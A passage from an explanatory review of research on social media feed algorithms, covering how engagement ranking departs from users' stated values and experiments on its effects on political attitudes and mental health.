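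Ranking by stated preference may therefore favour views people already agree with. Milli and colleagues discuss earlier research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which found the reverse for race and religion. There, engagement ranking showed people more of their own group, and using stated preferences reduced this. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side more by deliberate choice than by reflex.

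The small pool of tweets may have exaggerated the problem. About half of them came from the engagement ranking, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side. Many tweets also tied because people had only three possible answers for each one. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of the less hostile tweet instead of at random, hostility fell sharply and people did not see more from their own side.

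### Measuring values on X

For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked people about their values instead of about particular posts. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 active X users in the United States, matching the population on ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a survey about how much each of 19 basic values mattered to them. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz drew up the list, which includes caring, tolerance, achievement, tradition and the security of society. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values that posts expressed.

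A browser extension collected both the "For You" feed, which X's algorithm ranks, and the "Following" feed. Epstein and colleagues looked only at posts from followed accounts, so a dislike of strangers' posts can't explain their result. They estimated how strongly each value predicted that the algorithm would promote a post. They then used a rank correlation to compare the order in which the algorithm favoured the 19 values with each person's own ranking. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and around 0 if they are unrelated.

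Suppose someone ranks five values in the order caring, tolerance, achievement, security, tradition, and the algorithm favours them in the order tradition, tolerance, caring, security, achievement. The correlation between the two rankings is −0.2, close to the average for Democrats in the study. Tolerance and security have the same rank in both, so a correlation of this size means the algorithm's ranking is only weakly related to the person's, and somewhat opposed to it.

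| Compared with people's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by accounts they followed | about 0.30 | about 0.30 |
| What the algorithm promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| What the algorithm promoted (repeat study) | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| What they thought the algorithm promoted | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

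People followed accounts that broadly fitted their values, but the posts the algorithm picked from those accounts fitted less well. It ranked posts expressing tradition, obedience to rules and the security of society higher, and posts about caring for others lower. The mismatch for Democrats appeared in both studies. For Republicans, the correlation was close to zero in both, positive in one and negative in the other, so it is not clear that the ranking conflicts with their values at all.

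People may want to see posts that don't match their values. Someone who cares about tradition may open X for football, and a Democrat may want to know what Republicans are arguing. Still, there is some evidence that people want feeds closer to their values. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let people set how much each value should count in their feed. The resulting feeds matched people's personal values and differed substantially from their engagement-ranked feeds.

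### The loop that Epstein and colleagues infer

Epstein and colleagues propose that the mismatch arises because Democrats reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm learns from those replies to show Democrats more such posts. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded interactions, but X weighted them heavily. Under the April 2023 weights, replies would supply about two-thirds of the total weight if the other 93.2% of interactions were all likes.

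The study didn't observe this loop. Epstein and colleagues recorded interactions during the 24 hours after they collected the feeds, so those replies can't have shaped the feeds they analysed. The evidence on replies is also thin. They had value labels for 961 interactions by 149 people, and if 6.8% of those interactions were replies, the figures for both parties together rest on about 65 replies. They say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

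A simpler explanation also fits their data. The posts that received the most likes, reposts and replies across X fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'. An algorithm that promoted whatever was popular would therefore serve Democrats worse even if no Democrat ever replied in anger. Ziv Epstein, the study's lead researcher, told 404 Media that he didn't know whether the partisan difference came from what was on X or from how Democrats react to it.

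Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news article from the institute that helped fund the study, goes further than the data. It claims that the algorithm drifts further from what people care about as it gets better at reading their behaviour, but the study did not follow feeds over time. It also claims that people engage more with content they disagree with, but in the study this was at most true of replies. Likes and reposts, which made up over 90% of interactions, tended to go to posts that fitted people's values.

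### X's response

X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment, but Nikita Bier, its former head of product, replied in a post on X. He agreed that the system had favoured replies but wrote that "this is no longer true". According to Bier, the prediction of replies had been the largest source of ragebait (posts designed to provoke anger). In July 2026 X multiplied the effect of this prediction by 15 for friends' posts, and he wrote that the change cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Moon, 2026) reported that X also began boosting people's replies in their friends' comment sections that month.

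Bier's account is the best available evidence for part of the loop, because it describes what happened when X changed how replies count. But X hasn't published the data behind it, and the feeds in the study date from 2024, so they can't be used to check it. In the weights X published in August 2026, a predicted reply to a friend's post counted only four times as much as other replies. Either X had already reduced the boost or Bier was measuring it against something else.

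The signal in X's score closest to a stated preference is "not interested". According to Mick, X has also raised the penalty for it four times since August, though the weight of a like has risen even faster.

### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family, because research suggested that passively watching videos was bad for people. He expected time on the site to fall. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported from internal documents that the company also wanted to reverse a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017.

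To measure success, Facebook gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare, with multipliers for how close the people were. Tests in August 2018 showed that people spent less time on the site, but the fall in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users felt that their feeds had got worse. People did find posts from close friends more meaningful, as Zuckerberg had hoped. Internal researchers concluded that the harm from the weight given to comments and reshares outweighed this benefit, because misinformation and toxic or violent posts were unusually common among reshares.

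Part of the decline came from what people posted. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race, while posts on self-care and animals struggled. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. The people making these claims had an interest in their own reach, but Facebook's researchers heard similar ones from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India. Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing long before the company existed.

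Facebook's treatment of the angry emoji shows most clearly how a formula can get people's preferences wrong. In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) found that from 2017 the ranking counted each emoji reaction as five likes. Zuckerberg once publicly encouraged people to use the angry emoji on things they disliked, although this would make Facebook show them more of the same. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Facebook cut the weight of all emoji reactions to four likes in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020, and reduced the weight of anger to zero that September.

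Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that Merrill and Oremus made too much of anger, since the extra weight applied to every new emoji. The totals support this objection. According to a 2020 document, people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. If each emoji counted as five likes, the "angry" clicks would be worth 2.1 billion likes and the "love" clicks 55 billion. Anger can't have determined the ranking of the feed as a whole, but it could still have determined the ranking of the posts that attracted most of it.

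After the cut to zero, people saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, and their activity on Facebook did not change. Zuckerberg was less willing to accept a fix that might reduce engagement. In early 2020 his staff proposed dropping a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook had already dropped it for political and health posts. According to an internal memo, he was open to testing the change more widely but wouldn't launch it if it caused a material loss of "meaningful social interactions", which the company measured with a points system.

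### When engagement and satisfaction agree

Predicting what people will click on is usually better than not predicting anything. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they "actually" and "ideally" wanted to read various news articles, and trained a model on each set of answers. They then gave 6,488 other people one article each, either picked for them by one of the two models or chosen at random. Both models' recommendations did better than random articles on every measure, including whether people felt better off.

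The researchers then compared the two models using the 2,504 people for whom the models picked different articles. If the three groups were about the same size, the models picked the same article for roughly four people in ten.

| When the two models disagreed | "Actual" pick | "Ideal" pick |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
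| Felt better off (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Likely to use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Here, clicks matched what people enjoyed but not what they thought had done them good. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model of an impulsive and a deliberate self, except that the impulsive self's choice was also the more enjoyable one. Researchers who asked people whether they enjoyed a post would conclude that engagement ranking works, but they would conclude the opposite if they asked whether the post was worth people's time. Participants read only one article, and had to read it whether or not they had chosen it, so their stated willingness to return is weak evidence that a real platform would keep its users.

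### How general the gap is

Most of this evidence comes from Twitter, X and Facebook, where politics is common and replies or comments have counted heavily in ranking. There is less evidence from video feeds. Meta surveyed people while they watched its short videos, asking how well each one matched their interests. In *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), the company reported that its earlier rules of thumb were right 48.3% of the time when they marked a video as a true interest. Meta published the figure to explain why it was replacing those rules. Even a video that matches someone's interests may not be a good use of their time.

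To compare platforms, researchers would need to ask the same people about posts from each of their feeds, including whether they wanted to see each post, enjoyed it and found it worth their time. TikTok and YouTube rely much less on followed accounts, so a chronological feed is a poor baseline for them. A random sample of videos the system considered but didn't show would be better, though only the companies could supply it. If replies cause the gap, it should be larger on X than on services that rank mainly by watch time. If political content causes it, it should be small wherever people see little politics, as it was for Twitter overall in 2023.

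Outside researchers could test the reply loop by asking a random half of a large group of volunteers on X to stop replying to strangers for two months, while a browser extension records everyone's feeds. If Epstein and colleagues are right, the feeds of people who stopped should move closer to their stated values, with the largest change among those who used to reply in anger. If those feeds don't change, the mismatch more likely comes from what is popular across X.

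## Do feeds change political attitudes?

A feed can show people angrier and more partisan posts than they would choose, yet leave their beliefs unchanged. Researchers have tested for changes in belief by randomly assigning people to different feeds. In the largest experiments, removing algorithmic ranking from Facebook and Instagram had no detectable effect on political attitudes, while turning it on at X moved some opinions to the right. These seemingly conflicting results may be compatible, because removing an algorithm is a different experiment from adding one.

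### Who gains reach

When Twitter began ranking its feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), a team that included Twitter staff, used this group in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* to find out whose posts the ranking favoured. They defined amplification as

$$\text{amplification}=\frac{\text{share of users with ranked feeds who saw the posts}}{\text{share of users with chronological feeds who saw them}}-1$$

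If 30% of the first group and 20% of the second saw at least one of a party's tweets, the party's amplification is 50%.

"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" tracked 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020. In six countries, Twitter's ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In the seventh, Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was widest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals) and Britain (176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour). Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

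However, when Huszár and colleagues looked at politicians individually, they found no link between party and amplification. This is possible because a party's reach counts each user only once. Suppose two politicians from the same party each reach 100 people on chronological feeds, with no overlap, so the party reaches 200. On ranked feeds, each politician reaches 200 people, an amplification of 100%. If both reach the same 200 people, the party still reaches 200 and its amplification is zero. If they reach different people, the party reaches 400 and its amplification is 100%. The right's advantage therefore doesn't mean that a typical conservative politician got a bigger boost than a typical left-wing one.

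These figures probably understate the effect of ranking, because people with chronological feeds still saw what people with ranked feeds had chosen to retweet.

The ranking may also have favoured right-leaning accounts for how they behaved rather than for their politics. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the Twitter feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected in February 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. Right-leaning accounts again gained more from the algorithm, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Musk had replied to or retweeted it, and whether it was verified. Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 participants and in the algorithmic feeds of 179.

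The algorithm also amplifies different content for different users. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) used simulated accounts on X during the 2024 US election and found that after an account followed a few moderately partisan politicians and media outlets, on either the left or the right, its recommendations soon filled with like-minded accounts.

### Switching the ranking off

None of these studies measured attitudes. The first large experiments to do so came from a partnership between Meta and outside academics during the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research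 Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that, on Facebook, their exposure to uncivil posts fell by almost half, while the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds.

Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on how far apart participants were on the issues, how much they knew about politics, or their affective polarization, the gap between how warmly they felt towards their own party and towards the opposing one.

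A second experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), tested whether "echo chambers" polarise people. For a random half of 23,377 Facebook users, the researchers lowered the ranking of everything posted by friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. The share of such content in their feeds fell from 54% to 36%. Content from the other side rose only from 21% to 28%, because much of the replacement came from sources with no clear leaning. These users saw fewer uncivil posts, but were more likely than the control group to engage with each like-minded post they saw.

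None of the eight main attitude measures changed detectably. Seven estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on any of the eight measures. They also found no effect in any of the subgroups they had planned to examine, such as people with more extreme views.

Other experiments changed what people saw on Facebook and Instagram in different ways, with the same result:

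- Removing every reshared post from people's Facebook feeds cut the share of news from untrustworthy sources from 6.2% to 2.5% but did not change polarization, as Iyer reports.
- Removing political adverts for six weeks before the election had no detectable effect on polarization, turnout or opinions of the candidates, according to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, which covered more than 60,000 users.
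- Cutting content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% for three months had no measurable effect on more than 15,000 users' belief in false claims or on their polarization, according to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026).

The last result held even among people who had previously seen the most misinformation. Budak and colleagues had asked for experiments on heavy consumers of misinformation because they expect the harm to be concentrated among them. The result counts against that expectation, although the change affected only what people saw on Meta's platforms.

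Nyhan and colleagues suggest several reasons for their null result. Political posts made up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw, and most people also get information from television and friends. Persuasion is also difficult, especially during a heated election. For ethical reasons, they tested only a reduction in like-minded content, and they warn that seeing more of it might polarise people even if seeing less doesn't depolarise them.

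### Problems with the Meta experiments

Meta could not block publication, the academics took no money from the company, and they published their analysis plans before they had the data. But Meta's staff helped design the studies and choose the questions. The project appointed Michael Wagner, a political communication researcher, to observe it. He called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers" (quoted by Iyer).

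Facebook's ranking was also unusual at the time. After the election, while the control group in Guess and colleagues' experiment was using the ranked feed, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, as Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

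A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 such posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency measures had cut the ranked figure by 24% throughout the experiment and left the chronological feed alone, the usual ranking would have shown about 78. The reduction would then be 22%, about half of what the study reported. Bagchi and colleagues caution that the two studies measured untrustworthy content differently and covered slightly different periods.

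This criticism mainly weakens the claim that Facebook's usual ranking protects people from misinformation. It also leaves open the possibility that the usual ranking polarises people more than the calmer version did. If so, switching it off at another time might have had an effect.

Frances Haugen, the former Facebook product manager who leaked internal documents in 2021, objected to the timing for another reason. She said that by autumn 2020 thousands of users had already joined huge groups whose posts would flood a chronological feed (Stars and Stripes, 2023). If the algorithm had helped to fill those groups, users would still be in them after it was switched off.

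Tom Cunningham, an economist who had worked at Facebook and Twitter, argues in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* that the experiments were too small to test whether social media had polarized the United States. He estimates that they ruled out effects on affective polarization above 0.03 standard deviations (SD), while affective polarization nationwide had grown by 1.1 SD in 40 years. But the experiments changed each participant's feed for only weeks, and left their friends, family and past use of Facebook unchanged. Cunningham guesses that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times larger than such an experiment would measure, so a measured effect of 0.03 SD could mean a total effect of 0.3–0.6 SD, a substantial part of the growth.

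Cunningham nevertheless doubts that social media caused most of the rise in polarization. Polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, much of the later growth was among people without internet access, and other countries have not seen a similar rise.

### Switching the ranking on

All the Meta experiments on ranking began with people who already had algorithmic feeds. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also included people who didn't. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers could run the experiment without the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov. Of these, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay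 on it for about seven weeks.

A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey. The table compares people who switched feeds with those who started on the same feed and stayed on it. Positive numbers for opinions mean a move towards conservative positions.

| Effect, in SD | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
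| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All policy and news opinions combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except partisanship and affective polarization, while switching it off had no statistically significant effects. The combined effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move the average person from the 50th to about the 55th percentile of conservatism. On one of the questions included in that combined effect, 41% of those who had switched to the algorithm held a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who hadn't.

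The algorithm also changed what people saw. Conservative posts made up 17% of the algorithmic feed and 15% of the chronological one. The mix of sources changed more. Posts from news organisations fell from 27% of the chronological feed to 11% of the algorithmic one, while posts from political activists rose from 22% to 27%.

Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for most of the shift in opinion, although the sample was too small to establish this reliably. The conservative share of political posts rose only from 52% to 54% in their feeds, compared with a rise from 5% to 9% in the feeds of Democrats, whose views hardly changed. The amount of conservative content therefore can't explain the effect by itself. Republicans and independents may have been more receptive to it, or activists may be more persuasive than news reports.

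### Why switching it off might not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the two columns to whom people follow. Someone who switches to the algorithmic feed sees posts from activists they have never heard of, and follows some of them. If they later return to the chronological feed, they still see those activists' posts, so that feed no longer shows what they would have seen without the algorithm.

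Among people who started on the chronological feed, 12% of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account at the end of the study, compared with 8% of those who didn't switch. A browser extension also recorded what volunteers would see on each feed. After seven weeks with the algorithm, the share of posts by conservative accounts in people's *chronological* feeds was 9 percentage points (60%) higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. This estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5 points) and probably rests on fewer than 200 people. People who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed did not significantly change whom they followed.

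Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the claim that its effects persist is based on combining evidence from people who switched it on with evidence from different people who switched it off. This evidence makes it plausible that people keep following the accounts they started following while the algorithm was on, but it doesn't show whether the change in their opinions also lasts.

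People who had chosen the chronological feed were also slightly older, more educated and more interested in news than those who had not. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics did not remove the difference in outcomes, but the groups may still have differed in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much control they wanted over what they saw.

If the explanation is right, the Meta results are to be expected. The participants had already used ranked feeds, often for years, so earlier recommendations had partly shaped which friends, pages and groups appeared in their chronological feeds. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist not involved in the X study, told Science Media Centre Spain that its findings complement the Meta results rather than contradict them.

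The platforms also differ. About half the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X were political, compared with about 7% on Facebook, although the two studies classified posts differently. The studies agree on affective polarization, as neither found an effect.

The key comparison covered only 1,206 people on one platform, X, in the summer of 2023, and X has since changed its ranking many times. Participants knew which feed they had, and most self-reported whether they had stuck to it. The shift may not be rightward on a platform, or in a country or period, where left-wing posts attract more engagement.

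### Changing only the hostile posts

Experiments that compare whole feeds change hundreds of things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one thing in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published under another title in 2025. Before the 2024 US election, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that could reorder their algorithmic feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts with at least four. Flagged posts made up about 11% of the average feed.

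The experiment lasted ten days, but the extension did not change any feeds for the first three. For the next seven, it moved flagged posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. Each of these groups had its own control group, whose feeds did not change.

People who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100 (confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), while those who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes with about three years of the rise in affective polarization in the United States, though the estimates are imprecise. Seeing fewer hostile posts also made people less angry and sad while using the feed, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey. The researchers measured warmth only once after the experiment, on the following day, so that effect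 could fade too.

The two effects are similar in size, although the reduction in hostile posts was much larger than the increase. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. Cutting exposure by 91% removed roughly 15 of these, while raising it by 23% added about four. The added posts may each have had more influence because they all matched the reader's own politics, but the estimates are imprecise, so the true effects could also differ considerably in size.

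This experiment shows that a feed can change how people feel about the other party. But the comparison was with X's usual ranking, so it doesn't show that X's algorithm makes those feelings worse than a chronological feed would. A chronological feed also contains hostile posts from accounts people follow, which may be why Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarization. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge has since used browser extensions to test a wider range of rankings.

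Video recommendations have had weaker effects in experiments. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Naijia Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments in which nearly 9,000 people used an imitation of YouTube with real videos. The researchers made the recommendations either balanced or slanted towards one side. Even strongly slanted recommendations had little effect on people's views about policy. But the exposure was brief, and participants had no subscriptions on the site, so an early recommendation couldn't shape what they saw later by leading them to subscribe to a channel, as it can on X by leading people to follow an account.

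### What posters learn

Feeds could also affect politics through the producers' feedback loop, in which people learn from the feed what to post. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) calls ranking a "selection environment" for messages and argues that it can pose a serious risk even if it seldom persuades readers.

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), William Brady and colleagues analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. People whose expressions of outrage earned more likes and retweets than usual tended to express more outrage later. Two experiments with a total of 240 people, in which the researchers controlled the feedback, suggested that the feedback caused the increase. People react to each other's posts with or without an algorithm, but a ranking that shows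 outrage to more people also brings it more reactions, which further encourages users to express it.

Politicians have a stronger reason than most people to learn what a feed's ranking rewards, because doing so can gain them a much larger audience. Huszár and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking amplified some individual legislators by up to 400%, while others reached fewer people than they would have on a chronological feed. Agitation may explain part of the difference, since Efstratiou and colleagues found that agitating accounts gained visibility. Some European parties had apparently reached the same conclusion about Facebook, which they told that they had become more negative after its 2018 ranking change. Creators who earn a living from reach face similar pressure.

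Munger thinks that the audience's influence on producers is by far the largest effect social media has. It is also the effect that the experiments on individual users are least able to detect. Suppose that 10% of posts would be hostile if no platform ranked by engagement, but posters have learned from the ranking and now make 15% of their posts hostile. The ranking then favours those posts, so they fill 18% of an algorithmic feed. An experimenter who moves some users to a chronological feed will see hostile posts fall from 18% to 15% and conclude that the ranking adds three percentage points. Its full effect is eight points, but the comparison misses five of them because they affect both groups equally.

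Milli and colleagues make the same point about the experiment by Guess and colleagues, and it also applies to the one by Gauthier and colleagues. The missing effect isn't necessarily large. Posters also learn from television, party activists and donors, and no experiment has measured how much ranking has increased hostility in posts.

### What would settle the effect on elections

Existing experiments could easily miss an effect large enough to decide an election. Nyhan and colleagues designed theirs to detect, with about 24,500 people, a change as small as 1.6 percentage points in vote choice among likely voters, but a smaller change can decide a close election. Because precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, detecting a change of half a point would take about ten times as many people, or 250,000. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in 2020,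 so a company could run such a study, though outside researchers could not.

To test whether effects persist, the study should start with people new to the platform. One group would get a chronological feed for a year, and another would get an algorithmic feed. A third would get the algorithmic feed for six months and then switch to the chronological one. If Gauthier and colleagues are right, the third group should keep many of the accounts it found through the algorithm, and its opinions should stay closer to the second group's than to the first's. If its opinions go back to matching the first group's, following new accounts is not enough on its own to sustain the effect.

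Measuring the effect on supply would require changing the feeds of whole communities. A platform could stop predicted replies from raising a post's ranking in randomly chosen electoral districts and leave the ranking unchanged in the others. Researchers could then compare official results, turnout and surveys between the two groups, and check whether local politicians in the chosen districts became less hostile. Politicians with mainly national audiences would have little reason to change, so the test would work best in local elections. The platform would also have to keep a public record of other changes to its ranking during the study, to avoid the problem that Bagchi and colleagues found at Facebook.

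Effects on institutions would take longer to appear, so researchers would need to follow the same districts through several elections. They would record whether losing candidates accepted the results, how much people trusted election officials, and whether local newspapers began to tailor their stories to the feed. Even then, they would miss changes that affect every district at once through national parties and media.

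Such an experiment could also change who wins. Nyhan and colleagues had a rule for stopping theirs before the election if it affected participants' welfare much more than expected, but their participants had agreed to take part, and a district's voters can't all give consent. If the platform already plans to make a change everywhere, randomising the order in which districts get it would be easier to justify. That would still leave a few months to compare districts that have the change with those that don't.

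## Do feeds harm mental health?

Arguments about social media and mental health tend to merge three questions: whether using social media does harm compared with not using it, whether the ranking does harm compared with some other feed, and whether the feedback loop does harm. In a harmful loop, a low mood would change what someone watches, the recommender would adjust to the change, and its next recommendations would lower the mood further. Nearly all the good evidence is about use, though people often quote it as if it were about ranking or the loop.

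### Facebook's arrival at colleges

Facebook opened to one American college after another from 2004, so for a while some students had it and others didn't. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used a survey of students' health to compare the change in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that didn't have it yet.

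Suppose depression rises from 20% to 24% of students at the colleges with Facebook, and from 20% to 22% at the others. The estimated effect of Facebook is the extra two points, on the assumption that the other two would have happened anyway. The colleges that got Facebook early can differ from the rest, as long as their students' mental health would have followed the same trend without Facebook.

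Students' mental health got worse when Facebook arrived, and more of them reported that poor mental health had affected their academic work. *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health* (Todesco, 2022) gives increases of 9% for depression and 12% for generalised anxiety disorder. If these are relative increases, a 9% rise would take depression from, for example, 20 students in every 100 to about 22. Braghieri and colleagues think the likely cause is that Facebook led students to compare themselves unfavourably with others.

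Facebook reached whole campuses at once, so the estimate includes any effect on students who never joined. But the early site had profiles and friend lists without a feed of content, as *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out, so there was nothing to rank. The estimate is good evidence that a social network can do harm without a recommender, but it doesn't measure what a recommender adds.

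### Experiments in which people stop

The largest experiments on leaving social media involved more than 35,000 people and took place before the 2020 US election, as part of the same partnership with Meta that tested chronological feeds. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared people who left a platform for six weeks with people who left for only the first week. Both groups had agreed to leave, so the difference between them measures the effect of five more weeks away.

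Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook effect would move the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Northeastern University's *Taking a break from Facebook and Instagram can boost emotional well-being* puts the Facebook effect at 22% of the effect of an average psychological intervention, and the Instagram effect at 15%. Those percentages sound more impressive, but the average psychological intervention itself has only a small effect.

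The Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25. Allcott and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, so the pattern needs testing in other studies. The participants were adults, and some of the benefit may have come from missing the end of an unusually bitter election campaign.

In an earlier experiment by Allcott and others, people who left Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections gained about 0.09 SD in wellbeing. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) note in *World Happiness Report 2026* that people were happier during a month without Facebook, yet still wanted a significant amount of money to stay off for another month.

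Smaller trials report larger effects. In 2026, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* pooled 35 experiments in which 7,160 participants, mostly of college age, cut down on social media or gave it up, usually for one to three weeks.

| Outcome | Improvement, in SD | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.36 | 0.10 to 0.63 |
| Depressive symptoms | 0.22 | 0.12 to 0.32 |
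| Anxiety symptoms | 0.19 | 0.05 to 0.34 |
| Stress | 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.29 |

The pool can't include the Meta experiments, which alone had about five times as many participants. The pool's larger effects have several possible explanations. Someone in a small trial may give up every platform, while someone who leaves only Instagram can open TikTok instead. Small trials with disappointing results are also less likely to be published. Finally, participants know which group they are in, so those who expect a break to help may report that it did. The Meta design reduces this last problem a little, because the comparison group also took a break.

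Results varied widely between the pooled trials. Depression fell more with longer breaks, and anxiety fell more when the people cutting down had been heavy users of social media. This is what one would expect if heavy use caused some of the distress, but the trials also differed in other ways. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* estimates that a short-term worldwide reduction in social media use could relieve 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms, but this estimate applies a few weeks' results, mostly from students, to the whole world.

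There is little experimental evidence on adolescents. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) pooled only trials of college students or adults, with an average age of 23. *Reducing social media use decreases loneliness* (2026) reports a newer trial of young people who already had anxiety and depression, in which those who cut down became less lonely. More trials on people who are already unwell would be useful, because they are the people both sides in the dispute over adolescents worry about.

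### Using more than one means to

If social media makes people slightly unhappier, one explanation for why they use it so much is that they use it more than they intend to. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this in 2020 by studying about 2,000 American adults' use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers tested for habit formation, in which using an app today makes a person want to use it more tomorrow, and for self-control problems, in which people use an app more than they had planned to. To detect habit formation, they paid people to cut down for a limited time, and those people still used less after the payments stopped. To detect self-control problems, they let people set limits on their own future screen time. Someone who always did what they had planned would have no reason to set a binding limit, but people who could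 set limits used their phones substantially less.

A much simplified model shows how the two combine. Let *u* be minutes of use a day, *p* the use someone would plan, *s* the extra minutes they slip into, and *h* the share of yesterday's use that carries over as habit:

$$u_t = p + s + h\,u_{t-1}$$

Daily use settles at (*p* + *s*)/(1 − *h*), where *p* is the minutes a person would spend without lapses or habit, *s* is the minutes added directly by lapses, and *h* is the fraction of one day's use that habit adds to the next day's. If *p* is 40, *s* is 20 and *h* is 0.5, use settles at 120 minutes. Without the lapses it would settle at 80. Lapses of 20 minutes a day therefore account for 40 minutes, a third of the total, because each lapse also increases later use through habit.

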